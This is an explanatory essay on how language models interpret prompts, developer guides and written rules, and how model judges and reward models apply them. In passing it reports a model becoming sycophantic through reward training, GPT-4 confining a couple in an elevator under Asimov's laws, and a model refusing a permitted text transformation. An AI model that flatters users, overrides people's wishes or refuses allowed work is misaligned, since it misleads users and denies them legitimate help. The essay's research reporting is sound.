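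For the human thesaurus, ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether a change in a text was expected, unexpected or neither, given the instruction to edit it. For example, they might be asked about a text that became more disrespectful after someone was told to make it more professional. There were 27,084 possible pairs of instruction and result, so the workers labelled only the 1,260 that the models' thesauruses marked as clearly similar or dissimilar. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept an "expected" or "unexpected" label only if all three agreed.

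The two thesauruses can differ in two ways. An *unexpected side effect* is a pair that the model treats as similar but people call unexpected, as when asking for "light-hearted" text produces insults. An *inadequate update* is a pair that people expect to go together but the model treats as dissimilar, as when asking for a "thorough" report doesn't make it more detailed.

### What TED found

A clash between thesauruses only predicts a problem, so Jones and colleagues tested the predictions on text the models produced. The models edited answers to new ethical questions and wrote pieces such as blog posts and memos, with and without each phrase in their instructions. GPT-4 then judged which version was, for example, more "dishonest" or more "detailed". As a baseline, the researchers used pairs that would conflict with people's expectations, whether or not the model's thesaurus predicted a problem.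 The table shows the percentage of cases in which the text changed in the predicted way.

| | Llama 3 8B: TED | Baseline | Mistral 7B: TED | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected side effects, editing | 85.6 | 43.2 | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Unexpected side effects, writing | 79.7 | 48.1 | 66.5 | 36.6 |
| Inadequate updates, editing | 61.5 | 14.1 | 30.4 | 10.9 |
| Inadequate updates, writing | 28.0 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 6.6 |

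When the prompt asked for "enthusiastic" writing, Llama 3's text was more "dishonest" 97 percent of the time. Mistral's "witty" writing was more "disrespectful" 98 percent of the time.

Some of the phrases came from the 2023 constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. When Mistral edited its answers to promote the "value of freedom", they became more "manipulative" in 85 percent of cases. Constitutional AI trains models on edits of this kind, but the researchers didn't test Claude. Some predictions also failed badly. Editing for the "value of equality" was predicted to make Mistral's answers more "unethical", but it did so in only 9 percent of cases and made them less so in 59 percent.

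A phrase that had no effect would score about 50 percent if GPT-4 always picked one of the two texts, and less if it sometimes called a tie. The side effects score well above that level, but the inadequate updates mostly don't. The one exception, Llama 3's 61.5 percent, seems to come from only two pairs of phrases, judging by the published margin of error. So TED provides good evidence that phrases had unwanted effects in these models, but little evidence that they lacked expected ones.

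The 97 percent figure also measures only how often the enthusiastic text was more dishonest, not by how much. In one example, Llama 3's enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope presented water vapour in the Martian atmosphere as a possible sign of life. This is hype rather than an outright lie, and the prompts encouraged hype by telling the model to make the text "maximally" enthusiastic. An ordinary request might have a much weaker effect.

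The human thesaurus has a weakness too. Its instructions told workers to label any change that made the text worse, such as making it insulting, as unexpected. Even a worker who thought that attempts at wit often turn into insults had to follow this rule, so the labels partly record what people want from a phrase rather than what they predict. That may be more useful to a company choosing words for a prompt, because it wants to avoid insulting blog posts even when they are predictable.

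GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority of three people on 84 percent of 200 outputs, compared with 91 percent for an individual worker. People also saw the predicted change more often than GPT-4 did. But the 200 outputs covered only two pairs of phrases, and "dishonest" is harder to judge than "unpleasant" because a reader may need to check facts. GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the people who built the thesaurus. When the researchers used it in their place, the effects classed as unexpected included predictable ones, such as "playful" text being more "whimsical".

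Both models are small and date from before mid-2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication on newer ones. Outsiders can't calculate gradients for closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, but they could still run the final test by asking a current model for the same article with and without "enthusiastic" and having people compare the two. Jones and colleagues suggest replacing a troublesome word with a near-synonym, such as "energetic" for "enthusiastic", and the same test would show whether that works.

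### What a prompt leaves out

Even if every word in a prompt works as its writer expects, the prompt won't mention everything that matters. Suppose a company builds a travel adviser and a customer asks it to plan a seven-day trip to China in July. The company would probably want the reply to mention visas and the summer weather, but may not have thought to say so in the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt *underspecified* when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible.

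Researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements and left out the other ten. They then checked how often Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met each requirement, using short programs or model judges that agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time.

In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather. o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the three, did slightly better than average, at 44.7 percent.

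Yang and colleagues describe the models as guessing what the developer left out, but a model can also meet an unstated requirement because its default behaviour happens to suit the task. For example, a model that starts every answer with a summary will meet a requirement for one without guessing anything about the developer. The results on updates fit this explanation. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48 percent less likely to make its output easy to skim if the prompt hadn't asked for this. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. If the models had been inferring what developers wanted, the results should have been steadier, since what developers wanted hadn't changed.

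Stating every requirement in the prompt caused problems of its own. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. For instance, GPT-4o largely stopped using analogies and examples, although the prompt still asked for them.

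Including only some of the requirements in the prompt worked better. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that tried different subsets and kept the one that gave the best results. It tended to drop requirements that the model met by default. For Llama, accuracy rose by 3.8 percent and the prompts became over 40 percent shorter. However, the best subset depends on the model, so a developer would have to repeat the search after every model update and keep checking the requirements that the prompt no longer mentions.

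The study doesn't show whether people would fill the gaps any better, because nobody gave the same prompts to human travel advisers. The researchers also kept any missing requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, and a model that leaves out something the other two thought unimportant has hardly misread the prompt. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have different defaults and handle long prompts better.

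### One request, three readings

Gaps can also occur within a single sentence. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use Claude, gives this example of a request about a piece of a computer program:

> Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?

Hardly anyone who writes "Can you suggest changes to this code?" is asking whether the model is able to, though that is the word-for-word meaning and "yes" would answer it. The user may want a list of suggestions, or may want the model to improve the code directly. A *literal* reading stays close to the words, and a *liberal* one goes further towards what the user might ultimately want. A very liberal reader might rewrite the neighbouring functions too.

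Anthropic warns that Claude, when asked to suggest changes, will sometimes only suggest them, though the user may have wanted them made. It recommends that users who want the changes made write "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. But many people would probably also respond to a request for suggestions by only making suggestions, and a colleague who rewrote the function instead might annoy its author. Without a human baseline for such requests, we can't say whether suggesting the changes or making them is the misreading.

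The best response also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the code changed. If the model only makes suggestions and the user wanted changes, the user loses the time it takes to send another message, at a cost of $a$. If the model changes the code and the user only wanted ideas, the user has to undo the work, at a cost of $b$. Changing the code is better than suggesting when

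$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If undoing the work takes the user four times as much effort as sending another message, the model should change the code only if it is more than 80 percent sure the user wants it changed. It can also ask. Suppose answering takes half as much effort as sending a new request. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $p = 0.6$, the user's expected effort is 0.6 if the model suggests a change, 1.6 if it changes the code and 0.5 if it asks, so it should ask. If $p$ is 0.95, the expected effort from changing the code is only 0.2, so the model should make the change without asking.

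Two models could therefore infer the same probable meaning from a request and still act differently because their developers trained them to weigh these drawbacks differently.

### When models ask

A model must detect an ambiguity before it can respond with a clarifying question. Yang and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which models often failed to detect that a request was ambiguous. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier work that sorted chat models' responses to incomplete requests into types such as hedges, refusals and clarifying questions.

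Most of the information about 2026 models comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than the company's earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. OpenAI designed it to fill routine gaps from context and to ask when the answer could change the result. The drawback is that it may stop and wait when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on.

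OpenAI suggests prompts that developers can use to counteract this. One tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after confirming that it can. Another tells it to finish everything it already has permission to do before it asks a question. The question is then easier to answer, because the user can look at a finished change and approve it instead of having to imagine it.

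The advice on "can you..." suggests that indirect requests still cause some trouble. The model may understand them, though, since OpenAI presents the advice as a remedy for asking for confirmation too readily. Misunderstanding was more clearly the problem in the older models that *Implicature in Interaction* tested, as the smaller ones did worst on messages that hinted at a wish for guidance or expressed a feeling. OpenAI doesn't give figures for how often GPT-6 asks for confirmation, or how often users would have preferred it to ask.

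### What developers want from their models

The documents in which developers set out a model's intended behaviour also describe how it should interpret requests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. By the calculation above, the model should be almost certain of what the user meant before it acts, because the user may not be able to recover the files. OpenAI wants models to ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and its summary of the document says models should understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions.

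Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic says it prefers to give reasons for what it wants, so that Claude can apply broad principles to new situations. Specific rules make behaviour more predictable, but they can work badly in situations their writers didn't foresee or when a model follows them too rigidly. The company therefore uses strict rules only for a few high-stakes cases.

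Anthropic gives developers similar advice about prompts. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it recommends explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. A model that knows the reason can also avoid other symbols the engine might not be able to read. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also reports that the model tends to do better when it knows why the user is asking.

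Reasons don't settle how far a model should go, though. The same guide warns that Claude Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code. Anthropic suggests telling it that when a user describes a problem or thinks out loud, it should report what it finds and wait to be asked before fixing anything. *Prompting best practices* includes one prompt for developers who want Claude to make changes by default and another for those who want it to hold back. Offering both makes sense if users who write the same words want different things.

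Anthropic also recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context, and says that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. This is a good way to find missing information, but a prompt that is clear to people can still affect a model in unexpected ways. For example, Llama 3 wrote less honest articles when asked for "enthusiastic" ones, a request that would confuse nobody.

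### Are newer models more literal?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described some of their recent models as more literal than earlier ones. In a 2025 guide to its Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who liked earlier models going "above and beyond" might now have to ask for this. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 took them literally. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in "a literal and thorough manner".

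A model can become more "literal" in two ways. It can stop skipping instructions, which most writers would welcome, or stop inferring what they left unsaid, which may make it harder to use. According to Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model follows stated instructions closely but doesn't infer requests the user didn't make or extend an instruction from one item to others, particularly at settings that limit how much it reasons. Someone who wants the same formatting in every section has to say "every section, not just the first one".

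The guide's code review example shows how a model that follows instructions more closely can seem less capable. Suppose a company tells a model to report only high-severity bugs. An earlier model might have reported many minor ones anyway. Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find more bugs, but leave out those it considers minor. The company's test counts how many known bugs appear in the report, so the score would drop. Anthropic recommends asking for every bug along with an estimate of its severity, or replacing "high-severity" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could make a test fail. A careful human reviewer might also have left out the minor bugs, so here the more literal model may be the one that reads the instruction as people do.

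It is unclear whether the trend continues in the newest models. Anthropic's overview of its guides lists literal instruction following as a topic for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but not for Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence of a change, because many of the guides cover only what differs from the previous model. Anthropic does describe Fable 5 as good at handling ambiguous requests, and says a brief instruction now works as well as a list of every behaviour the developer wants to avoid.

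Developers also report that newer models need fewer instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises describing the desired result and leaving the method to the model, because detailed steps written for older models can lead to mechanical answers. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 percent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, without a measurable drop in scores on its coding tests.

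If the models had become literal in the sense of doing only what the prompt spells out, removing most of the instructions should have done more damage. But coding tests mainly check whether a program works, so they could miss changes in tone or in how often the model asks questions. Anthropic also acknowledges in *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Claude still has to rely on its best guess about what the user wants when the prompt doesn't cover something, and that longer tasks involve more such guesses.

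All of these descriptions come from companies writing about their own products and compare each model with earlier models instead of with people. A proper test would give the same incomplete requests to several generations of models and to a sample of people, and record whether each one acted, asked for clarification or did only what the words required. It would also vary how easily the user could undo a mistake, to separate differences in understanding from differences in caution.

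## Do models and people apply a written rule to the same cases?

A user who gets an unwanted reply can reword the request, but a developer who writes a rule for a model has less chance to correct its wording, because the rule has to cover a huge number of future conversations. Developers also can't check every reply by hand, so they often have another model judge whether the replies follow the rule.

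### How a judge's reading becomes the rule

In Constitutional AI, a model edits its own answers to fit a list of written principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on the edited answers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a second phase, in which the trained model writes pairs of answers and a judge picks the one that better follows a randomly chosen principle. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer the judge picks.

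The model learns from the judge's choices, so the wording of the principle affects the model only through those choices. Suppose the principle is to minimise harm, and a user asks for an opinion on a bad novel. A judge that takes "harm" to mean only physical injury has no objection to a frank answer, while a judge that includes hurt feelings will prefer a gentler one. Two developers could therefore use the same written rule with different judges and get models that behave differently.

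He et al. illustrate the problem with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. It later released them under the same law, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good.

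### How often judges disagree

To measure disagreement, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$ on a conversation $s$, the *entropy* of their verdicts on rule $c$ is

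$$D_c(s) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

Entropy is 0 bits when all five judges agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. The four-to-one value, for example, is $-(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2)$.

The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules on the full set of 5,000. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in over 85 percent.

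One dissenting judge breaks unanimity, so these figures may overstate how much the judges disagree. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13 percent of the time, the five would be split in about half of all conversations.

The researchers also changed the form of the rules. Anthropic's original principles were used to choose which of two responses better supported, for example, freedom and equality. The adapted versions require every response to support these values. It is hard to say whether a pancake recipe supports freedom and equality, so some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies.

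*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) also used comparisons between two responses. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote principles to explain which responses people had preferred. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 73.0 percent of the time. But a model agreed with itself only 80.5 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same model as judge.

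A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues found that a model given the whole list chose the same response as a simple majority vote over the separate principles 73.4 percent of the time. They conclude that a constitution can be evaluated only together with the model or procedure that applies it.

OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer and more detailed than these lists, but judges also disagree about how to apply it. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote hundreds of thousands of requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole Model Spec and judged 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models. Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the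 responses as either violations or ambiguous, compared with 35.5 percent for o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini.

The researchers summarise the judges' agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P$ is how often two judges agree on average, which was 72 percent. $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they flagged responses at random. They flagged about 40 percent of responses, so $P_e$ is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2$, or 0.52. This gives a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

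A user asked a model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged that declining complied with the Model Spec, which lets a model push back politely, as a conscientious employee would. Claude judged it a violation, because the Model Spec allows models to transform text that users provide. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of the disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights. Their requests were deliberately difficult, though, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. People might also disagree about the Holocaust request, but the researchers didn't ask any people to judge it.

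### One rule among many

A single judge can also interpret the same rule differently depending on which other rules it sees. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations. The judges saw either one rule or a simplified version of all 57 rules in the Model Spec. For 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, seeing all the rules made a statistically significant difference to how often the judge found a violation. The judge was almost always more lenient when it saw all the rules.

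In one conversation, a user asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The model replied that melatonin was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found no violation of any rule when given all 57.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the strictest of its verdicts on the separate rules. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30 percent with two rules to 40–80 percent with 57. But this measure would rise even if the judge read every rule the same way in both settings and just made occasional mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of responses each time it checks a single rule. If its mistakes are independent, 57 separate checks will wrongly flag $1 - 0.98^{57}$,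 or 68 percent, of responses at least once. The comparisons of individual rules are better evidence of leniency because they don't accumulate errors across rules.

It isn't obvious which reading is better. Lawyers have a principle that a text should be read as a whole, and someone asked only whether a reply is concise may be too strict about its length. Many of the largest shifts involved rules about style, but judges also became more lenient about rules that OpenAI gives its highest authority, such as the one requiring a model to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. A developer who trains a model with one rule at a time and then audits it against the whole document could be applying two standards.

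### The letter and the spirit

All of these studies compare models with other models or with themselves. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) included people. It used simple rules with a stated purpose, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. In each case, someone broke the letter of the rule, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither.

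| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the letter | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled customer with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Two friends having lunch | No | No |

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule. Both the letter of the rule and its purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model. Some of the cases came from an earlier study that may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also wrote new ones. People gave the letter slightly less weight in the new cases, where breaking it raised their ratings by 2.78 points, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. The researchers hadn't predicted this, but all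 four models shifted in the same direction, which they couldn't have done just by memorising published answers.

Four newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also came close to people's average ratings. Across prompts and rating scales, the median correlation was 0.91, and the lowest, for GPT-5 mini, was 0.775.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because half of the cases are easy. Nearly any reader will say that the customer with the noisy dog broke the rule and that the two friends didn't. Suppose people's ratings depend twice as much on the letter as on the purpose, with averages of 7, 5, 3 and 1 for the four kinds of case. If a model ignored the purpose and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1, its ratings would still have a correlation of 0.89 with people's. The stronger evidence is that purpose significantly affected every model's ratings, whichever prompt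 or scale the researchers used.

The models' ratings of the same case varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation for each case averaged 1.16 points for people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the models, even though the researchers had adjusted the models' settings to bring these figures closer. So if people are divided over the service dog, a model used as a judge may apply one side's reading almost every time.

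Irrelevant details can also shift how a model weighs a rule's letter against its purpose. In an earlier study, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on the purpose of a rule, and people who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on its letter. Nunes and colleagues told models about these time limits, although the limits did not change how long the models could process the question. The limits did not affect the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, but six other models changed some of their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people. These effects were much less stable across prompts than the effects of letter and purpose.

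In the most recent experiment, the researchers varied how much five newer models reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5 and two others. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on the letter of the rule when it reasoned more.

The results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who told judges to read a rule either narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose. They then took the conversations where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict each judge gave without any instruction. All five judges leaned towards the broad reading overall, whereas the models that Nunes and colleagues tested mostly gave the words more weight.

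The type of rule may explain the difference. "No dogs" has a clear literal meaning that can conflict with its purpose, but a rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity" is little more than a purpose. The judges read that rule broadly, while most leaned towards a narrow reading of a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. He and colleagues had no human baseline, so we can't tell whether people would read those rules more narrowly.

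### What counts as "landscaping"?

Courts often have to decide what ordinary readers would take a legal text to mean. In a US case about a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline, the question was whether his insurance for "landscaping" covered the work. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means, and argued that they were useful for such questions because they were trained on vast amounts of everyday text.

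In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. For each one, about 30 people had judged whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers put the same disputes to 15 models in nine formats. Some formats swapped the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered.

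Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine formats. Most of the models were small, and three gave the same answer to every dispute when asked a plain yes-or-no question. GPT-4 was far more stable and gave the same verdict in at least seven formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. One of the formats asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which would confuse many people too. The people in the study saw only one format, so the results don't show how much their answers would have changed in other formats.

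GPT-4 also came closest to people. With the plain question, its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation between disputes in how many people said the policy covered the loss. The researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for turning these probabilities into verdicts, which then matched the majority's 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time.

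One of the clearest differences between GPT-4 and people came in a case about an artist who filled a bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17 percent of people thought it covered the damage, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The researchers had added a phrase to the models' prompts that asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". GPT-4 may have answered that narrower question, since a bathtub is clearly inside the house.

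GPT-4's fit to people here corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, lower than most of those in the experiments on letter and spirit. The difference in models is one reason, and the choice of cases is probably another, because the insurance disputes depend on borderline meanings and include fewer cases that everyone finds obvious. Apart from GPT-4, the researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond pretraining and instruction tuning, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

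### Measuring a rule's ambiguity with people

Dong and colleagues developed a method called DELTA to help drafters find where people disagree about a rule before anyone has to apply it. Raters consider a series of realistic cases and say whether the rule permits each one and whether it prohibits it. A rater's answers are scored 1 if they say the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if they say it prohibits the case and doesn't permit it, and 0.5 if they say it does neither. The same paper's formula for total disagreement, $4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$, converts the average value $\bar{x}$ into an ambiguity score for the case, and the rule's score is the average over all cases.

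If every rater says "neither", $\bar{x}$ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum, even though no two raters disagree. A rule can therefore get a high score just because the cases have little to do with it. The formula separates doubt within each rater from conflict between raters, which matters because the drafter has to address them differently. If the raters are undecided, the drafter may need to say whether the rule applies, and if they disagree, the drafter has to choose between their readings.

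Dong and colleagues tested DELTA on 20 university policies about speech, using 20 real campus controversies as cases. For each policy they recruited 30 Americans, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash play 30 invented raters, such as a student activist and a university administrator. The two sets of scores ranked the policies in a similar order, but the correlation was only 0.48. Simulated raters could help a drafter spot wording that needs attention, but they can't replace human raters.

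Asking a model directly about a policy's ambiguity worked much worse, even with instructions to imagine how people with different views would apply the policy. The model may have been responding to vague-sounding language, which doesn't always lead to disagreement in practice.

### Making judges agree

He and colleagues tried two ways to reduce disagreement. The first leaves the rule unchanged and tells the judges how to interpret it, using 12 strategies adapted from the principles that courts use to interpret laws. They tested this on the five rules that had divided their judges most, and the judges generally disagreed less with the guidance than without it. Many of the strategies helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

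The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed revisions, and another judged conversations under each revision using all 12 strategies. The researchers looked for wording that made the 12 verdicts agree, and one version of the method also penalised large edits. The table shows four of the five rules they revised, with the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
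|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

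Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first two revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a pancake recipe arguably breaks the old rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one because it doesn't promote torture. The revision may have produced agreement mainly by making the rule easy to satisfy in conversations unrelated to torture. If a developer wants a model to speak out against torture when a user defends it, the new rule is weaker.

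Liao and colleagues tried similar remedies for judges that become lenient when they see many rules. Making the judge go through each rule in turn reduced inconsistency for three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Training worked better, lowering the inconsistency of Gemma 4 31B from 71 to 38 percent on new conversations. It mostly changed the judge's verdicts when it saw all the rules together, which the researchers had trained to match its verdicts on single rules. They note that training in the other direction would be equally valid, so developers still have to decide which reading they want.

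Revising the rules also helped. The two best revisions made 18 and 21 percent of conversations newly consistent, and made 4 percent newly inconsistent. Both added rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply, which the original list had left to the judge.

### Useful ambiguity and false agreement

Lawmakers sometimes leave a law vague on purpose, so that it can adapt to technologies nobody foresaw or so that people who agree on a goal can postpone arguments about the details. A developer might want a flexible privacy rule for the same reasons. He et al. accept this, but point out that legal systems limit flexibility by having courts follow earlier decisions and letting higher courts correct lower ones. When a model interprets a vague principle during training, there is usually no comparable process, and users may never find out which interpretation it used.

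Dong and colleagues also tested whether vagueness helps people agree. They scored the ambiguity of public statements about topics such as ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and found that more ambiguous statements were not reliably more likely to win support from opposing groups. In British discussion groups, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and strangers voting online may behave differently from politicians who need a deal. Still, the results give developers little reason to expect vaguer principles to be more popular.

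A more serious objection to these remedies is that judges can agree with each other and all be wrong. Entropy is zero whenever the judges are unanimous, even if every person would give the opposite verdict. This is a practical concern, because Kohli found that nine judges shared so many mistakes that they were worth about two independent ones. Consistency doesn't guarantee that judges follow the rule-maker's intent, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

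Developers could check for this by giving the same rules and cases to the people a rule is meant to serve. If people agree on a case and the judges don't, the judges need better instructions or training. If people are divided, the developer has to decide what the rule should mean and state it, perhaps with an example. If the judges all agree on a verdict that few people share, the developer can find the problem only by looking at the human answers.

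## Do model graders judge text as human readers do?

When a model grader decides whether a reply broke a rule, people can at least check the verdict against the rule. Many graders have the vaguer task of deciding which of two answers is better. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to train new ones. If a grader gives higher scores for something people don't value, such as extra length, models trained on those scores will learn to produce it.

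There are two main kinds of model grader. A *reward model* is typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of generating text (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). A *model judge* is an ordinary chat model prompted to score an answer or choose between two.

### How a slight preference grows

Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard *Bradley-Terry* model, the scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$ of two answers give the probability that people prefer the first:

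$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

If people choose a flattering answer over a plain one 55 times out of 100, the flattering one gets a score about 0.2 higher. Developers then train another model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

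$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Optimising for the score can turn people's slight preference for flattery into the model's usual behaviour. Suppose 10 percent of the original model's answers are flattering, and only flattery affects the score. The gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{0.2\beta}$, so the share of flattering answers rises to 45 percent at $\beta = 10$ and 86 percent at $\beta = 20$. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the original model has a similar effect, giving a flattering answer 81 percent of the time.

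Real scores also depend on accuracy and much else, so the growth depends on whether flattering answers are over-represented among high-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, and *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The case shows how a grader's scoring preference can affect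 answers to prompts where the grader wasn't used. It doesn't show whether that preference differs from people's, because OpenAI doesn't report whether people liked the goblins.

### Changing one feature at a time

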